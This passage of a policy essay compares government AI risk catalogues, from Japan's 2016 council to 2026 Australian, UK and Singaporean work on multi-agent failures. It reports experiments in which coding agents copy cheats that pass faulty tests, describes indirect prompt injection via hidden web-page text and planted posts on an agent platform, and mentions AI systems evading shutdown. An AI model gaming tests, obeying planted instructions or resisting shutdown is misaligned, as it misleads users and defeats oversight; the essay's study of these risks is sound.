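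Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to track how cheating spread over longer distances. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On the first problem, 11 per cent of the other agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30 per cent did so three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Conditions that the neighbours shared may explain some of that difference, so the experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause and effect.

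On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The same kind of network can therefore spread a behaviour widely on one task and not at all on another. Cheating also varied by model. With one accepted cheat in the record, cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for its gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A future catalogue would need separate figures for different AI systems, and data from work other than programming.

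The experiments also tested some responses to cheating. In the networks, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. In small teams, a warning in the chat left 20 per cent of agents cheating if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent if it was already marked as accepted in the record. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. The 2016 council called for system-wide measures of this kind but did not specify them.

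The council usually advises sharing information about an incident, but one result suggests that this can be risky when AI agents can read it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there went on to cheat themselves. People need to know how an attack or trick worked to prevent the next one, but some AI agents that read the same report may use it as instructions.

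## How other governments and expert panels build their catalogues

Japan's 2016 scenarios were mostly about robots. Newer catalogues deal mainly with AI agents, programs built on language models that plan a task and carry it out in several steps. Four government-backed documents from 2026 cover faults that pass from one agent to another, but they take very different forms.

Much like the Japanese council, cyber security agencies in the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote short stories about single incidents, which appear in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five ways the whole world might look in 2030.

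*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists failure modes, or specific ways a group of agents can fail, with only an occasional story. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that want to use agents, and it is also mainly a list.

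| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | GO-Science | Reid and colleagues | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Small scenarios | Whole futures | Failure modes | Types of harm |
| Who produced it | Six cyber security agencies | Government scientists | A research institute with government funding | A government agency |
| What it covers | One or more agents, with their tools and data | AI in general | Two or more agents that can affect each other | One agent or several |
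| Where entries came from | Weak points in agent systems | Combinations of six uncertainties | Research and talks with companies | Earlier guidance and company feedback |
| Categories | Privileges, design, behaviour, structure, accountability | Five futures | Failures of interaction and of governance | Five harms, plus risks from several agents |
| Ratings | None | No likelihoods | None | Factors for organisations to weigh |
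| Who should act | Developers, vendors and operators | Government policy teams | Whoever controls the agents or the rules between them | Organisations that deploy agents |

### Who asked for the catalogues

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the Gradient Institute to study agents that interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, July 2025) described six failure modes. The department then paid for the 2026 follow-up. It did not adopt the findings, and according to a disclaimer, publication does not commit the government to anything. The researchers also made no policy recommendations. Under this arrangement, they can point out gaps that no ministry has agreed to fill, but no ministry has to respond.

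The cyber security agencies wrote in their own names and gave blunter advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would be enough.

GO-Science produced its future scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the UK's science and technology ministry. It left out anything the UK government might do before 2030, so that officials could add a policy and ask what would change. The harms in the scenarios are therefore not forecasts of what will happen under the government's plans.

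### What counts as a network

In the Australian catalogue, agents form a multi-agent system if they can affect each other's actions or information in any way. Two agents that never exchange a message still form such a system if they both edit the same calendar.

This definition is much narrower than Japan's, which covers even a single AI that people reach over the internet. It would exclude most of the council's scenarios, including the robot that freezes when its connection slows down. Reid and colleagues also considered only agents built on language models, so they would not cover self-driving cars that send each other false information. Every entry in their catalogue is about interaction.

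An organisation may not know that the definition applies to it. If a company builds a chatbot for human customers and one customer sends an agent to use it instead, the company has a multi-agent system but controls only one of the two agents. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may misclassify such systems as ones they fully govern.

The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA include single agents in their catalogues. IMDA distinguishes three simple ways of combining several agents: they can work in sequence, each using the previous one's output; a supervisor can call on specialists; or a "swarm" of agents can work at the same time and hand tasks to each other. The design affects how far an error can travel. In a sequence it only moves forward, but in a swarm it could come back to the agent that made it and look like confirmation.

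GO-Science defined autonomy and agency in its glossary, but not a network of agents. Several of its scenarios include groups of agents that plan, delegate and check each other's work, as one feature of more capable AI.

### How they found their entries

GO-Science used the most formal method. In 2023 it worked with more than 70 experts to pick five factors that were important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations. After they removed the implausible and incoherent ones, 13 were left. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

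Experts who vote for a diverse set of scenarios do not necessarily pick the most likely ones, so an official should not assume that each of the five has a one in five chance. The government published this first set only in April 2025, and GO-Science replaced it in June 2026 because AI, investment and geopolitics had changed so much.

For the new set, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, which made six factors, and scored each future from 1 to 5 on all of them:

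| Future | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be bad, since a 5 for job losses means that AI mostly replaces workers. A low score can also be misleading, since even a 1 for capability means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

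Six factors with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so the choice of five scenarios matters a great deal. For example, none of the five combines the highest capability with good security. An official who wanted to know how to reach that combination would first have to write a scenario for it. GO-Science suggests an exercise for this called backcasting, in which officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

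The Australian researchers instead started from evidence, reviewing published studies and consulting people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They selected failures in light of the current evidence and did not claim that the list was complete. They found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose in mid-2026, so several entries rest on simulations.

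A catalogue built this way is easier to defend than one built on imagination, but it tends to miss failures that nobody has studied yet. The Japanese council had turned to scenarios because experience of a new technology comes too late.

The researchers' categories changed within a year. In 2025, the Gradient Institute (2025) had six failure modes:

- cascading reliability failures, where one agent's mistake spreads
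- communication failures between agents
- monoculture collapse, where agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses
- conformity bias, where agents go along with the group
- deficient theory of mind, where agents misjudge what others know or intend
- mixed motive dynamics, where agents' goals partly conflict

In 2026, Reid and colleagues treated similar models, conformity and mixed motives as risk factors, meaning conditions that make a failure more likely. Separating these conditions from the failures themselves is an improvement. Two agents that run on the same model may never fail, but they do fail if both approve the same wrong answer, which the researchers now call false consensus. The Japanese council never made this distinction, which is why opacity fits poorly among its risk categories.

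The 2026 catalogue sorts failures of interaction between agents into four groups. Two of these, miscoordination and the spread of errors, can occur even inside one organisation. The other two, conflicts between agents' incentives and damage to a shared environment such as a market, become important when agents from several organisations interact. The catalogue also lists failures in governing agents. For instance, investigators may be unable to trace which agent caused an accident, or people may be too slow to supervise the agents.

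IMDA began with harmful outcomes: agents may make errors, act without authority, treat people unfairly, expose data or disrupt other systems. Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds risks that arise among several agents. One is "agent sprawl", where an organisation creates so many agents that nobody manages them centrally. Another is conflict between agents, such as when a customer support agent offers a refund to settle a complaint and an agent that protects revenue blocks it.

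Singapore and Australia agree on many of these risks, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. IMDA cited the Gradient Institute's 2025 report for its list of multi-agent risks, and the institute's researchers recommended IMDA's framework a few months later.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a broader base, with more than 100 expert contributors from over 30 countries and international organisations (Liu and Yuan, 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*). According to Reid and colleagues, the panel found that agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to step in when something goes wrong, and that interactions between agents add further risks. This finding supports cataloguing such failures but is too general to replace a catalogue.

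### Why hardly anyone rates the risks

The Japanese council rated its scenarios, and the UK rates those in its National Risk Register. None of the four newer catalogues includes likelihood ratings. GO-Science argues that more data or better calculations cannot remove the deep uncertainty about AI, and it put likelihood estimates outside the scope of its work.

Reid and colleagues let each organisation decide which controls are worth their cost, for the more practical reason that the same failure can be trivial in one setting and disastrous in another.

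To help organisations make this judgement, IMDA lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is. For example, an agent that makes payments can do more damage than one that summarises meetings, and a system in which several agents make decisions together is harder to predict than one agent following fixed steps. Another factor is whether people can reverse the agent's actions, as they easily can when it schedules a meeting wrongly but not when it emails a customer.

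Organisations know their own systems, so they can probably rate them better than a national council could. But a government cannot just add up their ratings, because companies that each expect little harm may all rent the same agent and lose it on the same day.

China has tried an approach between a single national rating and separate ratings for each company. Its government drafted the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 with research organisations and leading companies (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a common scheme for classifying and grading risks, which regulators are meant to adapt to their own sectors. The framework is not binding. It covers effects on the labour market, which the Japanese council excluded from its risk categories.

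In July 2026, Chinese standard-setters published draft safety requirements for how AI agents interact with each other and with external tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026).

### Who has to act

The Japanese council did not assign its countermeasures to anyone. Reid and colleagues made this the organising idea of their catalogue, which has three tiers:

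1. One organisation governs every agent. It can apply all the controls itself.
2. Several organisations share a set of rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each governs its own agents, and the agreement or the platform governs what passes between them.
3. Agents meet on the open internet, where no central body is in charge. Safety then depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure.

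Price-fixing shows why the tiers are useful. When sellers' agents collude silently, as in the smart-grid scenario, the sellers profit and have little reason to look for the problem. Their customers cannot see it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace's rules to require every seller to monitor for collusion. They cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that German petrol stations' margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted simpler pricing software.

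A catalogue that covers only how companies manage their own risks would miss a risk that falls on somebody else. IMDA's framework has this weakness because it is addressed to the organisation that deploys an agent. It is also voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

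The Five Eyes agencies divided their advice by role. They told developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, for instance, and operators to monitor what agents do internally as well as what they produce. This makes it fairly clear who should do what within one system, but less clear who should act when a fault starts with one operator's agent and causes damage through another's.

### One fault in three forms

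In IMDA's example of a fault that spreads, an agent in a supply chain invents a stock figure, and the later steps order too much or too little. The same fault could occur in a hospital, a case that none of the four bodies used. One agent might report 4,000 boxes of surgical gloves when there are 400, so a second agent orders none and a third goes on scheduling operations.

A small scenario would continue the story until a nurse opened an empty cupboard. An official could use it in an exercise with hospital managers, asking who can stop the ordering agent and whether anyone still knows how to order gloves by telephone. Managers would benefit from finding out that they can't answer these questions, which are hard to ask about "cascading failure" in general.

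The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote a more technical story of this kind. Several agents divide up a task, and a small flaw makes them keep changing their plans and passing unclear jobs to each other. The extra traffic strains the system until parts of it fail. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. A second agent is compromised, false information spreads, and sensitive data is exposed.

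The story shows how an ordinary fault can create an opening for an attack, which a list might not. But it depends on many things going wrong in a particular order. An organisation that banned unapproved tools would prevent the ending, and might wrongly conclude that it had also dealt with the invented results. The agencies also don't set the story in a particular industry, so an official would have to work out who gets hurt.

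Reid and colleagues distinguish a cascading reliability failure, in which an agent accepts another agent's unintentional error, from a cascading infection, in which malicious instructions copy themselves from agent to agent. Attempts at the second have already occurred. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers recorded 506 attempts to plant instructions in posts for the agents that read them.

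The glove shortage is a reliability failure, and the catalogue lists three conditions that make such failures more likely: agents pass information in free text, they run on similar models, and nobody checks the final result against the original task. A hospital can look for all three before anything goes wrong. The catalogue also cites an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

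Reid and colleagues favour structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In this example, a structured handoff would catch a missing stock figure but would accept 4,000, because it is a valid number. A range check might flag the tenfold overnight rise in stock. It would be better still to check whether the whole system achieves its purpose of having enough gloves for every operation, but that requires someone to count the boxes.

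Asking a second AI to confirm the figure may help less than expected. In another study the researchers cite, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, if two models were both wrong about 100 stock figures, checking for disagreement would catch about 40 of the errors and miss about 60.

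The catalogue also describes what happens if the ordering agent belongs to a supplier, so that the hospital can no longer inspect it or reverse its decisions alone. The two organisations might even interpret the same form differently, if only one of them counts gloves in a delivery van as "in stock". They would need to agree on definitions and cancellation periods in advance.

This form is the most useful for anyone writing a technical standard or a contract. It is less useful for deciding how much the problem matters, because a minister would not learn from it how many hospitals use such agents, how many patients might be harmed, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

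GO-Science mentions cascading failures among AI agents in half a sentence of its Open Frontier scenario. In that scenario, companies and criminals can download highly capable models and easily remove their safeguards. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. The three causes given are misalignment, sabotage and "cascading multi-agent failures". GO-Science does not explain how a fault would pass between agents or how a cascade would lead to these outcomes, so nobody could use the description to choose a control.

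The futures are better for testing whether a control would last. Suppose the government required staff to approve every order that a hospital's agents place. In Slow Burn this might work well, because organisations give agents little autonomy and public opposition discourages some uses in healthcare. In Transformation Economy, agents carry out entire projects and people overrule them less and less, so the approval could become a formality and the hospital might run out of gloves even though staff had approved every order. In Open Frontier, the faulty model might be one that anybody can download, in which case no supplier could withdraw it from every hospital at once.

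A ministry could use the forms together by taking a failure mode from the Australian list, writing a story about it for one sector, choosing a response and then checking how well that response would work in each future. The order matters because a ministry that starts with the futures has to guess which failures to look for.

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care did start from GO-Science's futures, adapted them to health and care, and tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. It treated advanced AI as a given, so it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was reasonable for a study of how the health system should use powerful AI, but it excluded Open Frontier, which has the lowest capability score and is the only future in which GO-Science mentions cascading failures between agents.

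## Using the catalogue in principles, guidelines and law

The 2016 council gave Japanese ministries twenty scenarios, ten risk categories, and eight draft principles for AI developers. The ministries mostly used the principles. Japan presented these to the other G7 governments within about two weeks, and several are still recognisable in the guidelines that Japanese companies use today. The scenarios led to more scenarios for two years but had little visible effect on policy. A separate principle covered the links between AIs, the council's main subject, but only for a time.

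### Eight principles for ten kinds of risk

The 2015 study group had asked for research and development principles before the council existed. In April 2016, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 proposed eight principles and hoped that developers and governments in many countries would refer to them. It modelled them on the privacy and security guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that sets common standards for economic policy.

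The council did not match the principles with its ten risk categories, but the definitions suggest these pairs:

| Principle | What developers should do | Closest risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make it possible to explain and verify what the system does | Opacity |
| User assistance | Support users and give them suitable choices | Consumer interests, in part |
| Controllability | Keep the system under human control | Loss of control, communications network |
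| Security | Make the system robust and reliable | Security |
| Safety | Avoid harm to the life and health of users and third parties | Accidents |
| Privacy | Avoid violating the privacy of users and third parties | Privacy |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Dignity and autonomy |
| Accountability | Answer to users and others with a stake | None in particular |

No principle covers crime or democracy. The principle of user assistance covers consumer interests only in part, since it is mainly about choice and accessible design. It would not have helped the owner of the singing robot dog when the company behind it went bankrupt.

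The council dealt with some of these gaps elsewhere in its list of urgent tasks. It wanted work on consumer protection for products that need constant updates, and on how the police and courts should handle crimes involving AI network systems. It set no comparable task for AI that manipulates voters. The closest task was about who should take part in deciding how to govern AI.

The gaps probably arose because the council wrote the principles for developers. A developer can install an emergency stop but has less power over an owner who sends a working robot to collect money for fraudsters. The council could still have included a principle on crime, since developers of language models now train them to refuse requests that would help someone break the law.

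The council went into most detail on controllability, the principle that dealt most directly with links between AIs. It wanted developers to assess the risk from many AIs sharing a network, and what could happen if users or outsiders modified an AI, or if an AI modified itself. It then wanted them to consider limits on the AI's abilities and network access, ways to stop it in an emergency, and the goals and rewards it works towards.

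The council's advice on user assistance conflicts with one of its warnings. It recommended "nudges", which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others, and wanted developers to study default settings and when to intervene. But under dignity and autonomy, it had warned that AI might steer people's decisions without their noticing. It did not explain how a developer could tell a helpful nudge from manipulation.

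Many of the principles came from sources cited in the footnotes. The council cited eight principles for robots that the legal scholar Fumio Shimpo had proposed in October 2015 and modelled on the OECD's privacy principles. It also cited the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and a research agenda from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology. The council's ideas on limiting an AI's abilities and shaping its motives came partly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

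One footnote connects the principles with the study of risk. Under controllability, the council cited Takafumi Nakanishi's paper on unintended events among many AIs, the same problem it had placed in the communications network category. It also wrote that developers' principles should reflect risks as people identified them. The risk work probably contributed to the principles, but most of them would have made sense without it.

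### Takamatsu and the cabinet

The G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April, two weeks after the interim report. Sanae Takaichi, the minister responsible for MIC, chaired the meeting and handed out an English paper with eight principles for developing networked AI, as a starting point for discussion. She proposed that the G7 countries lead an international debate on such principles and on the effects of AI networking, with help from the OECD.

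According to ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議, the other countries agreed to hold the debate, which did not commit them to adopting the principles. Of the three documents the ministers published, only the list of joint actions referred to future principles for networked AI. The other two dealt with new technology more generally.

The Japanese cabinet took up the idea over the next five weeks:

- On 20 May it revised its Declaration to Be the World's Most Advanced IT Nation. The new text called for continuing discussion, in Japan and abroad, of principles for AI research and development, in view of the social and ethical problems raised by the spread and networking of AI.
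- On 2 June the government revised the timetable for that declaration. This version gave transparency and controllability as examples of what the principles should cover. It assigned the work to MIC and the Cabinet Office and scheduled it for fiscal years 2016 to 2021.
- On the same day the cabinet adopted its growth strategy, with nearly the same wording but without naming the ministries.
- Also on 2 June it adopted its annual economic and fiscal policy, which promised only to advance discussion of the social and ethical problems of AI. The relevant sentence mentioned neither networks nor principles.

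This was quick progress for an expert council that had started work in February. The cabinet had accepted that AI needed international principles, and these passages named two of the council's eight. They did not mention the ten categories, and they could not have included the scenarios, which the council did not publish until 20 June.

### What the scenarios changed

The original principles also predate the scenarios by two months, so the scenarios cannot be their source. The scenarios could still have influenced the revised principles, which the council published in the same report.

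The revised version keeps the same eight principles and names. By then the council had written two scenarios about crime and two about democracy, but it added no principle for either. It said that others could add, drop or merge principles later.

The details changed more. Under controllability, the council added the question of how to control an AI when part of the network is cut off. Under accountability, developers now had to explain and disclose information instead of just providing it. In a separate task on cooperation between AI systems, the council added integration tests.

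The scenarios may have prompted some of these changes. In one scenario, a robot freezes when its connection fails, and the council proposed integration tests in four. But the council gave no source for the point about a divided network, and for the wider task on cooperation it cited the industry project on coordinating autonomous AIs rather than its own scenarios. An engineer could easily have suggested both changes without reading the scenarios.

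The scenarios had a clearer effect on the council's list of future work. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 added a four-part task on them: write scenarios for more uses of AI, use the scenarios to deal with risks, keep revising them, and consider how the government should respond. The last part would have turned the catalogue into policy, but the council did not assign it to a ministry or set a date, although the cabinet had just done both for the principles.

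The successor council wrote more scenarios in the sector assessments of its 2017 and 2018 reports. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, from fiscal 2020 the council instead interviewed developers, service providers and users about what they were doing to make AI safe and trustworthy, and based its reports for 2020, 2021 and 2022 on those interviews. Interviews can show which precautions companies find practical, but they are less likely to reveal failures that no company has yet experienced, which the scenarios were meant to identify.

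### From developers' principles to business guidelines

The principles continued to develop. The following table compares the main documents that came after 2016:

| Document | Form | Scenarios | Risk categories | Links between AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI R&D Guidelines (2017) | Nine principles for developers | In a supporting assessment | Most, as principles | A principle of their own |
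| AI Utilization Guidelines (2019) | Ten principles for providers and users | In separate reports | Several, as principles | A principle of their own |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Five principles, plus advice to governments | None | Several, under broader headings | No separate principle |
| AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.1 (2025) | Ten principles for developers, providers and users | Examples of risks, without ratings | Several, as principles | A point under innovation |
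| AI Promotion Act (2025) | Law | None | Crime and leaks of personal data, as examples | No specific provision |
| Draft AI security guidelines (2025) | Technical measures | Attacks on two example systems | Security | AI agents excluded |

The successor council published its draft guidelines for developers in July 2017. It kept all eight principles and added a ninth, collaboration, under which developers were to consider whether their systems could connect and work with others. The 2016 report had already included this idea as a separate task, so the council could have added the principle without the new scenarios.

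The 2017 draft is nevertheless the strongest evidence that scenarios in general had influence. The council had prepared for it with the preliminary assessment of ten use cases. A developer who wondered why collaboration mattered could read about rescue systems that compete for the same supplies, but could also read and follow the principles without the cases.

Two years later, the council wrote guidelines for people who provide or use AI. It kept collaboration as a principle and told users to bear in mind that networking could create or increase risks. This was the closest a Japanese guideline came to the catalogue's original purpose. The council also added fairness, which was missing from the eight principles of 2016, and made human dignity and individual autonomy a principle. This principle has the same name as the old risk category, but it may not have come from the risk table, because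 it had also been a basic principle of the council's target society.

In April 2024, MIC and the economy ministry combined these two guidelines with the economy ministry's own guidance to form the AI Guidelines for Business. Collaboration is no longer one of the ten principles. The ministries moved the compatibility of AI systems to a point under the innovation principle, where a reader would probably see it as a way to encourage new products rather than a precaution.

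According to the AI Security Subcommittee's *AIセキュリティ分科会取りまとめ* (2025), version 1.1 of these guidelines covers systems with various degrees of autonomy, including robots and cloud systems. AI agents fit this description, so a company that runs several agents could apply each principle to each agent without considering what the agents might do to each other.

Some of the old categories returned in another form. Under the business guidelines, companies should watch for AI that manipulates people's decisions and act against disinformation. The 2016 council would have put these risks under dignity and democracy. The guidelines also separate technical risks from social ones, much as the council separated functional risks from legal ones. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that the ministries used the old table, because these are common ways to divide the subject and generative AI had made disinformation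 a widespread worry by 2024.

### Japan's part in the OECD principles

The OECD's AI principles, adopted in May 2019, cover inclusive growth; human-centred values and fairness; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Transparency, security, safety and accountability were already among the Japanese principles of 2016. Privacy and human dignity appear within the OECD principle on human-centred values.

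Some participants in the Japanese work expected it to lead to something like this. In June 2016, the council ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 wrote that the agreement in Takamatsu would start full discussion at the OECD and elsewhere. The council had an interest in this account because its ministry had made the proposal.

The same report shows that others were already at work. An OECD committee planned to study the benefits and problems of digitalisation, including AI, in 2017 and 2018. The White House had announced a review of the benefits and risks of AI in May 2016 and was holding four workshops. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence presented ten draft rules for researchers that June.

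Japan therefore probably helped to put the subject on the OECD's agenda early. It is harder to show that the OECD took its wording or its choice of principles from Japan, since so many lists had similar contents by 2019. The OECD also influenced Japan, as the council had modelled its project on the OECD's older guidelines. If the Japanese scenarios had any effect on the OECD, it was through Japan's principles, which the scenarios had hardly changed.

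### A law without a catalogue

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act set up a headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to draw up a basic plan, which the cabinet adopted that December. The Act requires companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and then give guidance or advice.

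The Act states that improper use of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and breaches of copyright, but it has no scenarios or list of ten categories. Crime was one of the two categories without a principle in 2016, so in this respect the Act is closer to the council's risk table than to its principles. However, all three are familiar concerns about AI, and nothing in the wording indicates that they came from the council.

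The Act's definition of AI is broad enough to include agents, but no provision deals with the links between them. If one company's agent misled another's and a customer lost money, the government could investigate under the general power, but it would have to work out for itself which company to advise.

The basic plan is a programme for government, and it is not a catalogue of risks either. Other people who had worked on the earlier policy thought legislation would be needed. The Engineering Academy of Japan's *Research on Social Implementation and Risk Management of Advanced AI* (2025), from a project whose members included Shimpo and the chair of both councils, Osamu Sudo, recommended developing social systems for AI, "including legal regulations". The summary does not specify what those regulations should require.

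### Attack scenarios that leave out agents

Scenarios appeared again in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' (MIC) work on security. In September 2025 the ministry set up an AI Security Subcommittee under Tatsuya Mori, a professor at Waseda University. According to MIC's *Holding AI Security Subcommittee* (2025), the subcommittee's task was to study technical measures against threats to AI and ways to promote those measures.

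The AI Security Subcommittee concentrated on two threats because an attacker can carry them out just by typing into a chatbot. In prompt injection, the attacker gives a language model instructions that make it do something its operator did not intend. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker gives the system so much to process that it slows down or stops.

In indirect prompt injection, an attack can pass through a link. For example, an attacker hides a sentence on a web page, telling any fact-checking AI to conclude that the page is true. A user then asks an AI whether the page is reliable. The AI reads the hidden sentence, follows it and confirms false information, although the user did nothing wrong.

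The subcommittee applied these threats to two imaginary services. One is a chatbot that looks up internal documents for a company's own staff. Its main risk is a user who tricks it into revealing data or plants instructions in a file. The other is a public chatbot that gets information from the internet. Attackers could overload it, extract its hidden settings or mislead it through a web page.

For each service, the subcommittee drew a diagram of the system's parts and the path of the data, then marked where an attack could enter and where a defence could stop it. These diagrams are more useful to an engineer than the 2016 entry on a hacked cloud service, which has none. The subcommittee also assigned defensive tasks, which the 2016 table had not done. The model's developer trains it to resist improper instructions, while the service provider checks inputs and outputs and limits the system's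 permissions.

The catalogue does not rate scenarios by likelihood or damage. The subcommittee advised companies to consider both for their own systems. It chose the two main threats partly because it thought they were relatively likely.

It left out AI agents on the grounds that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to settle yet which threats and defences were specific to them. It acknowledged that more autonomous systems with complex connections could bring threats that were more serious or different in kind, and it referred readers to a foreign list of threats to agents. The 2016 council, by contrast, had treated the lack of experience as a reason to write scenarios.

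Several companies objected when the ministry consulted the public. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published their comments with its replies:

- Cisco argued that the draft contradicted itself by warning about agents and then excluding them. The draft already covered an "orchestrator", which coordinates a language model with other systems. If the results went back to the orchestrator for another round, Cisco pointed out, the same diagram would describe an agent.
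- Fujitsu also saw an overlap between orchestrators and agents. It suggested a method designed for analysing threats to systems with several agents, so that companies could use the same approach as their systems grew.
- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, wrote that businesses were already using agents. It wanted the next edition to cover limits on what each agent may do and monitoring of how agents communicate.

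The ministry replied that an orchestrator follows a plan set in advance, whereas an agent decides and acts on its own to reach a goal. The ministry said it would watch developments and respond if necessary. Although the distinction is reasonable in principle, a company can turn an orchestrator into an agent by letting the model choose the next step, and the guidance would then stop applying just as the risk increased.

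The objection is somewhat stronger because companies were adopting the technology so quickly. In *生成AIのセキュリティをめぐる議論の現在*, the lawyer Izumi Hayashi (2026) wrote that many regarded agents as the greatest security threat of 2026. Hayashi explained that companies had designed their existing defences for human users, not for software that moves freely between systems and makes decisions in real time.

Commenters had more success with smaller points. After the consulting firm PwC asked for more attention to human error, the ministry added a note about configuration mistakes. It also added a note about attackers who tamper with the documents a chatbot looks up. But when a member of the public asked it to treat mass-produced disinformation as a security threat, the ministry answered that the guidelines were about leaks, unintended changes and stoppages. Of the ten categories from 2016, the guidelines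 clearly covered only security.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the public comment solicitation on the Guidelines on Technical Measures* (2026) announced the final guidelines on 27 March 2026, after 52 submissions. On 21 May, the ministry met representatives of telecoms companies, broadcasters, the postal service and prefectural governors to discuss high-performance models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, asked them to do more to prevent disruptions and leaks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures*. Three days earlier, the government had drawn up measures that included stronger defences for 15 key infrastructure sectors.

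The guidelines were of limited help here because they are about protecting AI from attackers, while the meeting was about attackers who use AI. Palo Alto Networks had raised this difference in the consultation. The 2016 scenarios would not have helped a telecoms company practise its response either, since none covered malware that uses AI.

### Advice without an owner

There are good reasons to keep this kind of guidance voluntary. The 2016 council doubted that officials could write precise rules for risks they could not predict, and a rule for the wrong risk can be hard to withdraw. Guidance is also quick to produce. The security subcommittee first met on 18 September 2025, and the ministry published the final text about six months later. The ministry can add a chapter on agents without asking parliament to change the law.

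International companies have another reason to prefer voluntary guidance. Cisco warned in the consultation that separate Japanese standards could raise compliance costs for businesses that operate in many countries. Because the guidance was voluntary, the ministry could answer that it was offering examples of measures rather than imposing a Japanese standard.

Voluntary guidance can also have legal effects. The AI Security Subcommittee thought that if a company's secrets leaked from an AI system, proper data management and the recommended measures could make it easier for the company to show that it had been keeping the information secret. This is one condition for protection under Japan's law on unfair competition. The company would still have to show that the information was useful and not publicly known. Companies may well find this legal benefit a better reason to act than a general appeal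 to be responsible.

This incentive works when the company that pays for the precautions also owns the secret, but it does little for people outside the company. Suppose a delivery firm's agent gives false information to a hospital's agent, and a patient misses a treatment. Better checks by the delivery firm might have prevented this, but the firm would pay for them and the patient would get most of the benefit. A voluntary list gives the firm little reason to pay for these checks, particularly if its competitors don't.

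The subcommittee expressly did not decide who is responsible for a given threat. This is understandable in technical guidance, because courts and contracts may divide liability differently from one case to the next. But assigning a measure to a developer or a provider therefore creates no duty to carry it out, and neither breaks the guidelines if each decides that the other should pay for it.

The same weakness affected the 2016 scenarios at an earlier stage. Nobody had a duty to read them, respond to them or update them. A government could change that without regulating companies. It could assign each scenario to a ministry and require that ministry to publish, by a set date, what it had done or why it had decided to do nothing. The cabinet's June 2016 timetable already named the bodies and years for the development principles. A similar entry for the hacked cloud service scenario would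 have made someone in government responsible for finding out who could shut the service down.

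## Checking the catalogue against later events

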